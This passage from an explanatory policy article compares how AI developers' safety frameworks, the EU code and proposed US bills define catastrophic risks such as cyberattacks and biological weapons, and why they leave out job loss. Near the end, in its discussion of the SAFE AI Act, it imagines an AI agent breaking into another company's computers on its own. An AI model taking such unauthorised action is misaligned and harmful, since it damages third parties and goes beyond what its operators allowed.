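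The condition would also exclude many ordinary cyberattacks. Binance says it replaced nearly all of the affected assets within days of the October 2026 theft, so the harm to its customers was largely repairable. OpenAI's thresholds therefore concern much greater abilities. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

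OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The announcement is weaker than a finding that Astra is Critical, but OpenAI has evidently built systems close to that threshold.

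OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with the law. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion and adds harmful manipulation to the list. An incident could therefore count as a severe harm for legal purposes and still fall far below the bar in OpenAI's voluntary policy. When it published the framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the voluntary policy was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

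### Biology before hacking

Unlike the Delphi study, the company policies treat biological weapons and cyberattacks separately, and two of the three give more attention to biology.

In April 2026, Google added a lower level to its framework for models that could help cause "significant but not severe" harm. Among the forms of misuse, only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats have this level. Google says automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could reduce the damage from a model with dangerous hacking ability, so it doesn't recommend stricter protection against theft of such a model. It considers defences against some biological and other weapons harder to build.

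This distinction is reasonable because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a government facing a new disease has to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. But the difference is smaller for old equipment in a hospital or power station, which engineers may be unable to update without switching it off.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Yet *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks governments to make developers test for "offensive cyber operations" as one of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic also includes cyberattacks among the risks it assesses in a separate document for complying with SB 53.

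Anthropic checks its models for hacking ability, but its voluntary policy doesn't specify how much of that ability would trigger stronger safeguards. One reason may be that the policy reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher threshold than California's. Still, the gap is awkward for a company whose model has found so many security flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic cited thousands of serious flaws, found by its Mythos Preview model in every major operating system and browser, as evidence that the risks are real.

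### How a biological threshold works

A model reaches Anthropic's lower biological threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage but does not have to be new. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached this threshold.

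That did not prove the model could enable a student to carry out a biological attack, and in the 2025 laboratory trial AI made little difference to whether novices finished the core tasks. But a company that waited for proof would add safeguards only after people had access to a dangerous model. Treating the threshold as reached does less harm, though the filters may also block legitimate questions from biologists.

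At this level, Anthropic promises to screen requests and answers for dangerous content with automated filters, with exemptions available to vetted users. It also promises to pay outsiders who find ways round the filters and to protect the model from theft, because a thief could remove the filters. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to these protections whatever its competitors do.

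The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as Covid-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities but lacks one of the few hundred leading specialists it would normally need. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist at every stage from designing the weapon to releasing it. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, which biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply to use, had not crossed it.

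Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. To see how such a jump could occur, suppose that making a weapon takes five difficult steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the next model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all five 59% of the time. Testers who measured each step separately would see the success rate rise by half, although the chance of completing all five had risen more than sevenfold.

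Real steps aren't independent, and a team can repeat failed steps, so the actual jump could be smaller or larger. Still, the example suggests that companies should test whole projects as well as separate skills. That is difficult in biology, because a complete test would involve making something close to a real weapon.

Google tries to deal with sudden progress by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous level. If a model reaches one, the company investigates before the next model can reach the dangerous level. This works as long as models improve by less than the safety margin between two rounds of tests, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

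Anthropic also revised its higher threshold in May 2026, six months before it judged Mythos 5.2. The company said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. That may well be true, since the science is young. A badly worded threshold is worth correcting, and Anthropic lists each revision publicly. But the company writes the threshold, changes it and decides whether its own product has crossed it, which is more discretion than outsiders would normally give a company subject to a safety rule.

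### A broader report without a ranking

Governments also commissioned a broader assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. It classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as misuse risks and effects on the labour market as systemic risks, but doesn't rank them by severity or probability.

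The report describes criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyberattacks, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. On biological weapons, it notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. It is hard to tell, according to the report, how much practical obstacles such as getting materials still hold attackers back. The report finds no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about what will follow.

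Refusing to rank the three is defensible, because a ranking would mean weighing a harm that is already happening against one that may never happen. But the report shows that experts can treat unemployment as a serious risk from AI without comparing it to a pandemic. Governments that want to act on its whole list would need to do far more than test new models for safety.

### The case for a short list

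Anthropic argues that the four risks in its proposal to governments are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly says its framework should address risks in proportion to their severity. On this view, a regulator with a small staff should focus on disasters that could happen before anyone had time to respond.

The stronger argument for treating biological misuse differently from layoffs is that a company can train a model to refuse to give instructions for making a virus, since few people have a legitimate reason to ask for them. It can't prevent layoffs this way. An accountant who asks a model to check 500 invoices may be saving an afternoon, or may be showing an employer that the department needs one fewer accountant. The request is the same in both cases, and the employer decides whether someone loses a job.

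Unemployment is therefore easier to address through taxes, labour law and welfare. A company can leave jobs out of its safety framework and still address them elsewhere, as Anthropic did in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a paper on possible policies such as retraining grants and taxes on the use of AI.

But companies don't apply this principle consistently. Google and the EU code include harmful manipulation, which also depends heavily on context, since persuasion can help someone stop smoking or spread a lie about an election. OpenAI considers many manipulation risks better suited to monitoring after release than to testing beforehand, but still lists them. A company could likewise monitor how its customers use AI to replace staff and publish the results, even if it couldn't prevent layoffs.

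The principle also works poorly for data centres. AI companies choose where to build or rent them and can pay for the power lines they need, so they have more control over this burden than over layoffs at a customer's company. The better reason to leave it off a list of catastrophes is that it is small, at an extra $10 a month. Planning authorities and electricity regulators can deal with it without testing any model.

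### Who benefits from leaving things out?

Critics object both to what the lists omit and to who draws them up. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told them this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. OpenAI still planned to handle persuasion through its rules for users and by watching for misuse, but the change shows how easily a company can remove an item from a voluntary list.

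The EU's list became narrower too. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters went back and forth on what to include, and early drafts covered violations of fundamental rights. In March 2025, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, and several colleagues protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to rights and democracy. They argued that a code shouldn't narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. The final version partly meets their objection by requiring companies to consider rights when they look for additional risks.

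Unlike Etzioni and Benifei, Senator Bernie Sanders is mainly concerned about jobs. In October 2025, he published a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within a decade, and in December he called for a national moratorium on new data centres. None of the five texts covers job loss, which worries most Americans, or data centres.

Sanders's remedies include a tax on automation and a 32-hour working week, neither of which would fit in a company's safety tests. This supports the argument that job loss belongs in a different kind of law, but it doesn't show that legislators will pass one. If they pass rules on bioweapons and then consider AI dealt with, treating job loss separately, though sensible, won't have helped workers.

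The suspicion that a short list suits companies is partly justified. None of the five texts requires a company to assess unemployment before each release, which would mean publishing estimates of how many of its customers' employees it expected to replace. Even on the dangers the lists cover, the voluntary policies leave room for commercial pressure. Google can take into account whether rival models already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. This is reasonable, because one cautious company can't prevent a disaster that a careless rival causes, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

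Self-interest can't explain the whole list, though, because a company choosing dangers for its own convenience would be unlikely to choose ones that could oblige it to halt development, as OpenAI's Critical level can. The list isn't unpopular either, since large majorities of Americans support safety standards for AI even if they slow progress. The public mainly objects to what these texts leave out.

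### What the federal bills would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, so SB 53's disclosure rules could remain in force.

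| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some harm |

The power to block a model would be the largest change, because a company whose tests found a dangerous biological ability would no longer have the final say on whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic supports giving a government agency this power, although its proposal leaves open whether the agency should act directly or go to court. The Next Web notes that Anthropic has used such calls for regulation before to set itself apart from competitors. That gives the company a commercial advantage, but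 the rules would also apply to it.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when a model harms third parties through actions that nobody intended. For example, a developer could face a claim if its AI agent broke into another company's computers on its own. A worker replaced by the same agent probably couldn't use this rule, because her employer would have intended to replace her. It is unclear how far the rule would help victims if a criminal deliberately used a model to attack a hospital.

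The same draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This is the measure most likely to affect jobs, because companies can't replace workers with abilities that models don't yet have. Slower growth would give workers and governments more time to adapt, even if officials imposed the limits only to prevent cyberattacks or an epidemic. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.
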